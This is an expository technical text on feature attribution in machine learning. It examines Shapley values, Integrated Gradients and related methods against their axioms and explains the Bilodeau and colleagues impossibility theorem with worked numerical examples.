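Non-zero scores for irrelevant features matter because they can be larger in absolute value than the scores of relevant features. Huang and Marques-Silva searched all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features and found an example. The function outputs 0 when x1 = 0 and exactly one of the other three features differs from its value in the input (0, 0, 0, 1), and 1 otherwise. At this input, changing x2, x3 or x4 alone turns the output from 1 to 0, while changing x1 alone has no effect. The only minimal sufficient set is x2, x3 and x4,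 so x1 is irrelevant. But x1 scores −0.172, which is larger in absolute value than the 0.120 that each relevant feature scores.

The negative score makes sense because, when some of the other features are unknown, x1 = 0 allows an output of 0, whereas x1 = 1 would rule it out. Once the other three features have their present values, x1 no longer affects the output. Shapley values average over both situations, while relevance concerns which features can guarantee the prediction.

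Such reversals are common among small Boolean functions. For 62% of the four-feature functions, at least one input has an irrelevant feature that outranks a relevant one. Across all functions and inputs, there was about one such case for every ten inputs. Cases where every irrelevant feature outranks every relevant one are much rarer, with a little over 1,500 among about a million inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can get non-zero scores, and relevant ones zero, in functions with arbitrarily many features. These functions are not a sample of trained models, but Huang and Marques-Silva also found reversals for between 3% and 59% of inputs in models trained on six public datasets.

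Relevant features can also score exactly 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example using a regression tree with two binary features. The tree outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it outputs −0.5 for x2 = 0 and 1.5 for x2 = 1. At the input (1, 1), x1 alone determines the output. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x1 is known, and 1.25 when only x2 is known. Adding x1 first therefore raises the average by 0.25, and adding it second lowers it by 0.25, so x1 scores 0. The whole 0.25 difference between the output and the overall average is credited to x2, even though x2 cannot change the output while x1 = 1. The paper describes similar failures for continuous and differentiable models.

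They also quote a defence of SHAP that appeals to its wide use and its role in published discoveries, and rightly answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. A better defence is that SHAP was never meant to identify sufficient sets. It divides the difference between the model's output and the average output among the features, and it does so correctly in the regression tree. But a user who takes a score of 0 to mean "this feature did not matter" would still be badly wrong about x1.

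### Changing the game

*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the definition of u rather than to Shapley's formula. It keeps the average over orders but sets u(S) = 1 if S is enough to guarantee the prediction and u(S) = 0 otherwise. In the regression tree, x1 then scores 1 and x2 scores 0. In the four-feature function, x1 scores 0 and the others score 1/3 each. With this definition, a feature's score is always above 0 if the feature is relevant and 0 if it is not.

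The new scores are likely to be harder to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva had already pointed out that, for a class of Boolean circuits where ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Computing a score that is 0 exactly when a feature is irrelevant would also decide relevance, so such a score is unlikely to have a fast exact algorithm.

A program called nuSHAP therefore estimates the new scores by sampling orders. For complex models, it tests only a sample of inputs when checking whether a set of features guarantees the prediction, so an input outside the sample could break the guarantee. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings of the top features with SHAP's, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.84 for decision trees on a small dataset of flowers but 0.0 for a network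 that classified handwritten digits. The two programs estimate different quantities, so their disagreement does not show which one is more useful.

The new scores are also never negative and always add up to 1, so they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. For a numerical output, the user must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. If changing any one of a classifier's n features alone could overturn its prediction, only the full set is sufficient, and every feature scores 1/n. This happens even if one feature would need only a slight change to overturn the prediction and another would have to take an extreme value.

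## The axioms and what they settle

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment for testing attributions that separated errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or side effects of unnatural test inputs. They therefore started from axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have, and asked which methods satisfy them.

### Six axioms

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the model's output minus its output on the baseline. For the gloves at (2, 1), with an empty drawer as the baseline, the total must be 1. Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1) and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5), so both pass. Occlusion fails because it gives (1, 1), which adds up to 2.

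The dummy axiom requires a score of 0 for any feature that never affects the output, whatever the values of the other features. RISE breaks it by giving the scarf 0.25, and Shapley values with conditional removal break it by giving the unused postcode 0.15.

Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The gradient violates this axiom on the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Guided backpropagation violates it on the gloves example when the baseline is (2, 0). Adding the right glove raises the output from 0 to 1, but the right glove scores 0 in the network x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2).

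Sundararajan and colleagues treated sensitivity as a consequence of completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this holds only for methods that give unchanged features a score of 0. For example, the function x1·(1 − x2) rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 0). A method could attribute the whole increase to x2, which did not change, and still satisfy completeness.

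Symmetry requires two features to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the function's output and they equal each other in the input and in the baseline. The glove function is symmetric, but the axiom does not apply at (2, 1) because the two values differ. At (1, 1) it does apply, so a complete method must give each feature 0.5.

Integrated Gradients is undefined at (1, 1), because the whole line from (0, 0) lies on the kink, where the function has no gradient. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes the same problem for the maximum of two features. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0, so it returns (1, 0) if the network is x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) and (0, 1) if it is x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1).

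Linearity requires the attribution of a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. (Bilodeau and colleagues use "linearity" for a different condition, about models that are sums of one-feature functions.) For example, the minimum and maximum of x1 and x2 add up to x1 + x2, so their attributions at the input (2, 1) should add up to (2, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1) for the minimum and (2, 0) for the maximum, while Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.5). Both pairs add up to (2, 1). Guided backpropagation violates linearity even when a model is only multiplied by −1. Negating x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) changes its scores from (1, 0) to (0, −1), when linearity requires (−1, 0).

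Implementation invariance requires equal scores for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues test it with two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Their inner parts differ only when x1 is below 1, where both networks output 0. At (3, 1) both output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g. LRP gives the same two results as the Rescale rule if its denominators leave out the biases. Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule as implementation invariant in one of their tables, which this example contradicts.

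Failing implementation invariance can make a method fail other axioms. Because f and g are equivalent, the network f − g always outputs 0, but DeepLIFT gives it scores of (−0.5, 0.5), which breaks the dummy axiom. Adding such networks to a symmetric one can also break the symmetry axiom. Any method that satisfies both linearity and the dummy axiom must be implementation invariant, because the difference between two equivalent networks ignores every feature.

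### The dispute over shifted inputs

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) proposes a further requirement, input invariance. The scores should not change if someone adds a constant to the inputs and adjusts the model to cancel it out. Suppose the bank in the loan example starts recording debt relative to the $30,000 average. The applicant's recorded debt changes from 5 to 2 and the model's constant from −6 to −12, so the logit is still 2. But input times gradient changes from (18, −10) to (18, −4).

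Kindermans and colleagues tested this on two networks that classify handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same images with values from −1 to 0. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both networks, but input times gradient did not. Integrated Gradients gave the same maps with a black baseline but not with a baseline of zeros. Kindermans and colleagues also constructed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in several methods' explanations of a digit.

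It is debatable whether Integrated Gradients is at fault. In the second encoding, zero means white, so the zero baseline compares the digit with a black image in one network and a white image in the other. These comparisons can reasonably produce different attributions.

A rival axiom, affine scale invariance, requires attributions to stay the same when the baseline is shifted or rescaled along with the input and the model is adjusted to match. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives the example of temperature, whose score should be the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom, and the cat would disappear from its attributions if the shift were also applied to the baseline. This seems a better requirement because it separates a change of units from a change of comparison. The experiment is still a good argument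 against input times gradient, whose baseline is always zero, and against software that uses a zero baseline by default.

### Methods against axioms

The table below assumes that attributions are calculated exactly and that removed features are replaced by their baseline values, except where it names another kind of removal. "If no biases" refers to ReLU networks with a zero baseline. For DeepLIFT and LRP, linearity refers to networks joined at their outputs. If the baseline is a distribution, symmetry also requires that distribution to be symmetric in the two features.

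| Method | Completeness | Dummy | Sensitivity | Symmetry | Linearity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, input times gradient | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Guided backpropagation | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| LRP, proportional rule | if no biases | if no biases | if no biases | if no biases | yes | if no biases |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
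| Integrated Gradients, where defined | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Occlusion | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| RISE | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| LIME without sparsity penalty | no | depends on weights | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley values, single baseline or independent removal | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley values, conditional removal | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

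Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a single baseline satisfy all six axioms, yet they divide the credit differently in the glove example. Choosing a method therefore involves more than choosing which axioms to keep, contrary to what Sarpong and Commey suggest. The next table gives the results for min(x1, x2) at (2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0) unless otherwise stated.

| Method | Left gloves | Right gloves | Sum |
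|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, input times gradient, LRP, DeepLIFT (Rescale), Integrated Gradients | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation on x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation on x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT (RevealCancel), RISE, unweighted LIME | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| LIME, width 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
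| Occlusion, Sequential Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values, two features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values, three separate gloves | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

The methods agree in the first row partly because the glove network has no biases. Scaling the input up from zero therefore never switches a ReLU on or off, and the gradient stays the same along the whole line. With biases, the methods can give different attributions. For the network f above, input times gradient gives (3, −1), while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5).

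### Shapley's theorem

Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule for dividing a game's value among its players satisfies completeness, symmetry, the dummy axiom and linearity for all games with a given set of players. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts with games whose value is 1 if every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. By the dummy axiom, players outside T get nothing. By symmetry and completeness, the members of T split the value equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity determines its division too.

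The two-feature glove game is already one of these simple games, so each kind of glove gets 0.5. With three separate gloves, the game is

(L1 and R) + (L2 and R) − (L1 and L2 and R)

where each bracket is 1 if all the gloves in it are present. The right glove gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each left glove gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

Symmetry is stricter here than in the earlier list because it applies to the game instead of the model. The game depends only on whether each kind of glove is present, so the pair of left gloves and the single right glove are interchangeable players. They must therefore receive equal shares at (2, 1), which the model's own symmetry does not require.

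Sundararajan and Najmi also found an error in Lundberg and Lee's version of the theorem, which omits the symmetry axiom as redundant. For the product x1·x2·x3 with all features equal to 1, a method could always add the features in the same order and give the last one all the credit. Such a method satisfies Lundberg and Lee's three conditions but does not give the Shapley values.

### The theorems about Integrated Gradients

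Sundararajan and colleagues' argument that Integrated Gradients is unique had two steps, both with gaps. They first claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. They then claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

The first step relied on a theorem by Friedman about sharing the cost of a project, where higher demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks have neither restriction, and Lundstrom and colleagues show that this allows methods whose paths double back. Their example is x1·x2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path raises x2 to 1, raises x1 to 1, and then lowers x2 back to 0. Raising x1 while x2 is 1 gives x1 a score of 1, and lowering x2 while x1 is 1 gives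 x2 a score of −1. This method satisfies all four axioms, but a path that only moves forward could not produce a negative score, because between 0 and 1 the function never falls when a feature rises.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual ones. For smooth models, they prove that the methods satisfying this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the averages over paths that never double back. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths do not run along kinks. Integrated Gradients belongs to this family, and so do Shapley values with a single baseline, which average over paths that change one feature at a time.

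Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the second step. Symmetry constrains the path only when two features have equal values in the input and in the baseline, so a method can use a straight path in those cases and a bent one otherwise. At (2, 1), it could add the right glove first and give attributions of (1, 0). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that affine scale invariance closes this gap. Counting left gloves in twos would turn (2, 1) into (1, 1), where symmetry requires a straight path. Since the choice of units must not matter, the path must also be straight at (2, 1).

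The repaired theorem holds the baseline fixed and allows only a single monotone path. Shapley values with a single baseline also satisfy symmetry and affine scale invariance, so the theorem excludes them only because they average over several paths. Using one path saves computation but doesn't necessarily make the scores better.

Other axioms do distinguish Integrated Gradients from Shapley values. One is proportionality, which requires scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), the output is 216. Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Shapley values give 170 and 46. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that only Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality together with completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity.

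Shapley values satisfy demand monotonicity, but Integrated Gradients does not. The axiom requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers the feature's score. Suppose a function counts the pairs of gloves in a drawer, allowing fractions, and the drawer has one right glove. When the number of left gloves rises from 0.9 to 1.1, their Integrated Gradients score falls from 0.9 to 0, while their Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

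Neither axiom seems compulsory. Proportionality makes sense for investors in the same fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit it is less natural for machine learning. They also doubt that a single best method exists.

### One theorem, many games

Shapley's theorem guarantees unique values for a given game, but Sundararajan and Najmi show how much depends on which game is chosen. A single baseline, independent removal and conditional removal each define a different game with its own Shapley values. For the homeowner from the north, the values were (0.5, 0) with independent removal and (0.35, 0.15) with conditional removal. Both are correct for their own games, so the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them.

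Satisfying an axiom in the game does not guarantee satisfying it in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features. With conditional removal based on the training data, the seven unused features got non-zero scores. If a tiny amount of noise made every patient's values unique, any one value would identify the patient, so whichever feature came first in an order would get all the credit. Averaged over all orders, the ten features would get equal scores.

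Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that conditional removal breaks linearity, but their two-feature example drops unused features from the game before computing the scores. If both features stay in, the scores satisfy linearity.

Even Integrated Gradients can be described as a Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi split each feature into many tiny steps and treat every step as a separate player. In a random order, the features advance at nearly the same rate, so almost every order stays close to the straight line. For smooth functions, the Shapley values approach the Integrated Gradients scores as the steps get smaller. The same happens with the gloves at (2, 1), where the right glove's share is 1/2 with two players, 2/3 with three, and approaches 1 as the steps shrink. The two methods give the gloves different scores because they define the players differently.

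### What the scores are for

These theorems all concern dividing a total, and a correct division may not answer the user's question. With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score. The functions 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and x/2 both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, so for the input x = 2, every complete method with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 1 in both. But raising x above 2 increases the second function and leaves the first unchanged, so a user cannot tell from the score whether a higher x would help, even though the score satisfies every axiom.

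## The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

At x = 2, the functions 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and x/2 got the same score, although only x/2 was still rising. In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an attribution method is complete and also linear in a sense they define, no way of reading its scores is guaranteed to answer questions about the model's behavior near the input better than guessing would. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and the usual version of SHAP.

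### Reading scores as a hypothesis test

The theorem is about a user who has to choose between two hypotheses about how the model's output changes when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value. For recourse, one hypothesis is that the output rises with the feature and the other that it falls. The user sees the attribution scores but cannot run the model.

The user can follow any rule for turning scores into a decision. The rule can use every feature's score, depend on the input and the baseline, and involve chance. Mathematically, it is a function h that takes the list of scores and returns the probability of choosing "rises". A user who looks only at the sign of the feature's score sets h to 1 when the score is positive and 0 when it is negative.

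Bilodeau and colleagues judge a rule by two numbers. The true positive rate is the lowest probability that the rule chooses "rises", taken across all models whose output rises. The true negative rate is defined the same way for "falls" and models whose output falls. Both are worst-case guarantees, so a rule that is right about 99 rising models and always wrong about the hundredth has a true positive rate of 0.

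A user who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 70% of the time has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a true negative rate of 0.3. The two rates add up to 1 for any guess of this kind and to 2 for a perfect rule. If the scores contain reliable evidence about the two hypotheses, some rule using them should reach a total above 1.

### Complete and linear

Completeness has its usual meaning, with a distribution as the baseline:

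Σj aj = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here aj is the score of feature j, and X is an input drawn from the baseline distribution.

Linearity is a condition on additive models, which are sums of functions of one feature each:

f(x) = g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gn(xn)

A method is linear in this sense if feature j gets the same score in f as it would get if gj were the whole model. The loan model is additive because it is the sum of 3·x1 − 6 and −2·x2. Income alone would score 6 and debt alone −4, the same as in the full model. The glove function is not additive, so the condition does not constrain its scores. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can therefore divide the credit for the pair of gloves differently and still both be linear.

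Complete and linear methods cannot disagree about additive models. Since gj has only one feature, completeness gives that feature the whole difference:

aj = gj(xj) − E[gj(Xj)]

The ordinary axioms lead to the same formula. Ordinary linearity makes the score of feature j the sum of its scores in g1, g2 and so on. The dummy axiom makes all of these scores 0 except the one in gj, which completeness determines.

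The theorem rules out a complete and linear method that also guarantees better-than-chance answers about local behaviour. Completeness and linearity can coexist, since Integrated Gradients and the usual version of SHAP have both. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) incorrectly write that Bilodeau and colleagues "prove that completeness and linearity cannot coexist".

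### The theorem and its assumptions

For any complete and linear method and any rule h, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

true negative rate ≤ 1 − true positive rate

So the two rates add up to at most 1, which a user can already achieve by guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must give some weight to values of the feature outside the neighbourhood, meaning more than δ from its current value. The class of possible models must also contain enough piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments. Networks with ReLU units compute such functions.

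The conclusion can be false if the class of models is not rich enough. A user who knows that the model is linear can usually recover the slope from the score, as with the loan model, because the slope is the same everywhere. The proof relies on models that can behave one way near the input and another way on the way to the baseline, as neural networks can.

### Two models with the same score

In an example with a single feature x, the input is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0. The neighbourhood around the input has a radius of 0.2, so it runs from 0.8 to 1.2. A rising model has a slope of +1 in this neighbourhood and a falling model has a slope of −1, but both output 1 at the input. Outside the neighbourhood, both models bend so that they also output 1 at the baseline.

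| Model | Formula | f(0) | f(0.8) | f(1) | f(1.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 − 0.25x + 1.25·ReLU(x − 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Falling | 1 + 0.25x − 1.25·ReLU(x − 0.8) | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each score is f(1) − f(0) = 0, because completeness requires a single feature's score to equal the whole change in output. Integrated Gradients computes the score by averaging the slope along the line from the baseline to the input. In the rising model, the slope is −0.25 for the first 80% of the line and +1 for the last 20%, so the average is −0.2 + 0.2 = 0.

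Any rule h receives a score of 0 for both models, so it chooses "rises" with the same probability, h(0), for each. Its true positive rate is at most h(0), because the rising model is one of the models for which "rises" is the correct answer. Its true negative rate is at most 1 − h(0), because the falling model is one of the models for which "rises" is the wrong answer. The two rates therefore add up to at most 1, as the theorem states. More computing power or a more sophisticated rule makes no difference, because the rule's input is the same for both models.

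The same argument works for any score, not just 0. Both models score c if their output at the baseline is 1 − c and the neighbourhood is left unchanged. For a score of 3, the output at 0 is −2. The rising model then climbs from −2 to 0.8 before it reaches the neighbourhood, the falling model climbs from −2 to 1.2, and both score 1 − (−2) = 3. For a score of −3, both models start at 4.

By the theorem's standard, trusting the sign is therefore worse than guessing. A falling model with a score of 3 gives this rule a true negative rate of 0, and a rising model with a score of −3 gives it a true positive rate of 0. Flipping a fair coin achieves 0.5 for both. These are worst cases, and the sign may be right about most models that people actually train, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

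The same construction works with a baseline distribution. Suppose half of the baseline's weight is at 0 and half is at 1.1, which is inside the neighbourhood. The rising model outputs 1.1 at 1.1, so an output of 0.9 at 0 makes its average 1 and its score 0. The falling model outputs 0.9 at 1.1, so an output of 1.1 at 0 gives it the same average and score.

The models have to change more outside the neighbourhood when little of the baseline's weight lies there. If 1% of the weight is outside, raising the average by 1 requires raising the outputs there by 100. The construction fails if no weight is outside. For example, with a baseline of 0.9, the rising model scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the falling model scores 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so the sign distinguishes them correctly.

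### More than one feature

Real models have many features, but the other features' scores do not help the user. By linearity, each feature's score in an additive model depends only on that feature's one-feature function, so the construction can replace one of these functions without changing any other score.

Suppose a lender uses the model 3·x1 − 20 + g(x2), where x1 is income and x2 is debt, again in tens of thousands of dollars. The function g is either the rising or the falling model from the table. An applicant earns $60,000 and owes $10,000, and the baseline applicant earns $40,000 and has no debt. With either g, income scores 3 × (6 − 4) = 6 and debt scores 0.

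The applicant's logit is 18 − 20 + 1 = −1 under both models, so the lender probably turns them down. If they pay off $1,000 of their debt, the logit falls to −1.1 with the rising g and rises to −0.9 with the falling g. The two models give the same output for the applicant, the same output for the baseline and the same attribution scores, but the applicant would need opposite advice about paying off debt.

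With more features, the construction can give each one its own local behaviour and score. Bilodeau and colleagues describe the resulting models as having arbitrary behaviour near the input and arbitrary attributions. Conversely, two models that are identical throughout the neighbourhood can have very different scores.

Additive models are usually considered the easiest case for SHAP, because SHAP recovers the contribution of each one-feature function exactly. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that even then the scores may carry very little information. In the paper, an explanation is informative if it can rule out some set of predictions on a random sample of inputs that knowing only f(x) would leave possible. By this definition, SHAP values with independent removal are uninformative for additive models built from decision trees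 of unlimited depth.

The reason is similar to the one behind Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, but it applies to predictions anywhere, not just near the input. The formula for an additive model constrains only gj(xj) and the average of gj. A deep tree can match both and still output any values on any finite sample of other inputs, by giving each of them its own tiny branch. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for single trees with a known limit on their depth. But being informative is a weak standard, and they stress that an explanation can meet it without being useful.

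### Recourse and spurious features

For recourse, the rising model's average output is 1.1 just above the feature's current value and 0.9 just below it. The falling model has these averages swapped. The feature has the same score in both models, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to tell them apart better than guessing. A user therefore can't reliably tell from the sign of debt's score whether more debt would help or hurt.

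For spurious features, the user has to decide whether the output is constant in the neighbourhood or varies significantly. The flat model in the table represents the first case, and either of the other two can represent the second. All three score 0, so a score of 0 does not show that the model ignores the feature near this input.

A high score does not show that the model uses the feature there either. The function 1 − 3.75·ReLU(0.8 − x) outputs −2 at the baseline, rises to 1 at x = 0.8 and stays at 1. The feature scores 3 at x = 1, but the function is flat throughout the neighbourhood. An auditor who investigated only the highest-scoring features would examine this one and miss the feature of the rising model, which scores 0.

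These scores can correctly describe the effect of removing a feature completely. If x is the strength of a watermark on an X-ray and the baseline is an X-ray without one, a score of 0 in the rising model means that removing the watermark would leave the output unchanged. An auditor may care more about that than about the effect of making the watermark slightly fainter. For an additive model and a single baseline, the score measures the effect of complete removal exactly. The theorem applies to questions about a neighbourhood that does not contain the whole baseline.

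### Why the gradient does better nearby

The gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the example, the gradient is +1 for the rising model, −1 for the falling one and 0 for the flat one, so it tells them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient does this when the neighbourhood is small enough.

Complete and linear methods do no better when the neighbourhood is smaller. If the radius is 0.001 instead of 0.2, the two models can be straight lines up to the edge of the smaller neighbourhood and change slope there. Both still output 1 at 0 and at 1, and both still get a score of 0.

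The radius within which the gradient is reliable depends on the model. Suppose the output rises with a slope of 1 between 0.99 and 1.01 and falls with a slope of −1 everywhere else. At x = 1, the gradient is +1, which is correct for a radius of 0.01. It is misleading for a radius of 0.2, since the output is 1.18 at 0.8 and only 0.82 at 1.2. The rising model in the table has the same gradient but rises throughout this neighbourhood, so at this radius too, no rule for reading the gradient is guaranteed to beat guessing. Other models could have an even narrower rising stretch, so no single radius is safe for all of them.

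Günther and colleagues identify which restriction on the model solves this problem. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even if the user knows a limit on how steep it can be. They become informative if there is also a limit on how quickly the slope can change, because the slope at nearby points then has to be similar to the slope at x.

Complete scores still fail under that restriction. The quadratics 1 − x + x² and 1 + x − x² have no kinks, and their slopes change slowly and steadily. Both output 1 at x = 0 and at x = 1, so a complete attribution at x = 1 with baseline 0 gives both a score of 0. The gradient distinguishes them, because their slopes at x = 1 are +1 and −1. This suggests that the main problem is the comparison with a distant baseline rather than a peculiarity of ReLU networks.

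A complete score is still the better measure of how much a feature has contributed compared with the baseline, as the saturation example showed.

### How often the sign is wrong

A natural objection to the theorem is that it concerns the worst possible model, while users deal with ordinary ones. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this by showing that, on average over a simple family of polynomials, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction in which the output changes at least a quarter of the time. Their proof requires a baseline with mean 0.

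Four quadratics are enough to show how such errors arise. Let the input be x = 0.4, and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The baseline has mean 0, and its square has mean 0.64.

| Model | Output at 0.4 | Average baseline output | Score | Slope at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + x² | 0.56 | 0.64 | −0.08 | 1.8 |
| x − x² | 0.24 | −0.64 | 0.88 | 0.2 |
| −x + x² | −0.24 | 0.64 | −0.88 | −0.2 |
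| −x − x² | −0.56 | −0.64 | 0.08 | −1.8 |

The score has the wrong sign for half of the models, x + x² and −x − x². These two models also have the steepest slopes, so the sign is wrong where the direction matters most. The score mostly reflects the sign of the x² term because the x terms average out over the baseline and the x² terms do not. The slope mostly reflects the sign of the x term.

This kind of result is weaker than the theorem in one respect, because it is only about the sign. Someone who knew that the model was one of these four could identify it from the score, and would learn that scores of ±0.08 have the wrong sign. The theorem covers every possible rule, including rules like this one, but it needs a larger class of models. The average-case bound shows that frequent errors can occur with very simple functions, but not that signs are useless, since an error rate of a quarter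 would still be better than guessing.

### Which version of SHAP is linear

Bilodeau and colleagues prove in an appendix that SHAP with independent removal is linear even when the features are correlated. In an additive model, adding feature j to any set of present features replaces the average of gj with gj(xj) and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the feature's contribution is the same whatever order the features are added in. Correlation does not matter because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. The theorem therefore covers KernelSHAP's usual practice of filling in absent features from random rows of the data.

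Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional removal to future work. It violates their condition whenever it gives credit to a feature that an additive model ignores, as it did with the postcode, because that feature's term in the model is 0. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that in a linear model, an unused feature is guaranteed a conditional score of 0 only if it is independent of the others.

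Conditional SHAP can also fail. If the features are independent, the two versions of SHAP give the same scores and the theorem applies to both. The same failure can occur with correlated features. Suppose every past applicant owed either nothing or $10,000, and those in debt tended to earn less. The lender's model gives the same outputs for all of these applicants whether g rises or falls. Every conditional average is therefore the same, and so are the conditional SHAP scores. The applicant still can't use them to decide whether to pay off $1,000.

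### Methods outside the theorem

Occlusion and LIME are not complete, so the theorem does not formally cover them. The proof's argument still applies to them if they replace a removed feature with a fixed baseline value, because they then run the model only on combinations of the input's values and the baseline's values. The rising and falling models agree at 0 and at 1, so they give matching outputs on all these runs and must receive the same scores. The proof uses completeness only to show that a one-feature score depends on the output at the input and the average output on the baseline. Any method whose scores on these models use only that information has the same weakness.

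The theorem also applies to users who look only at the ranking of the features. Two models with identical scores have identical rankings, so discarding the sizes of the scores cannot add information about local behaviour.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) argue that the theorem does not apply to their method, which ranks the internal components of language models. The method trains masks of many different sizes to find which components to keep to preserve a chosen behaviour. They give two reasons. First, the method learns an ordering, which stays the same if a constant is added to all the scores, so completeness does not constrain it. Second, the user chooses the loss function that the method minimises. They present this as what Bilodeau and colleagues had called for, "a method that directly optimizes the task".

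The choice of loss is the more convincing reason, since an ordering derived from complete and linear scores would be as uninformative as the scores. But the method is only as relevant as its loss. Training it to preserve a model's answer reveals which components are necessary for that answer, and someone with a question about recourse would have to build that question into the loss.

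## How far the theorem reaches in practice

Ordinary training might never produce the models used in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, trained ten neural networks on each, and took 20 test examples. They moved single features by 10% of their range and checked how the output changed. They then tested whether the attribution scores could be used to tell if the output rose or fell with the feature, which matters for recourse, and if it varied at all, which matters in the search for spurious features.

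SHAP and Integrated Gradients were near chance almost everywhere, with true positive and true negative rates that added up to about 1. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on image data.

Plain accuracy can make such results look better than they are. If the output rises with 80% of the features, someone who always answers "rises" is right 80% of the time.

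LIME's better results may arise because its usual software for tables replaces removed features with random values, some of which fall close to the original. If it used a fixed baseline value, LIME would share the weakness of complete methods.

These experiments are a good reply to the complaint that the theorem applies only to contrived models, but they don't show why the scores failed. Even in the linear loan model, income's score has the wrong sign for everyone who earns less than the baseline, unless the user divides the score by the difference from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues compared the undivided scores with the correct answers, so it is unclear how well the divided scores would do on trained networks.

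### Single pixels and regions

One of the image datasets was CIFAR-10, whose photographs have 1,024 pixels each. Changing one pixel by 10% of its range usually has a tiny effect on a classifier. Even the gradient was near chance on images, although it provably works for small enough changes. The image results are therefore weak evidence that complete methods have a special problem.

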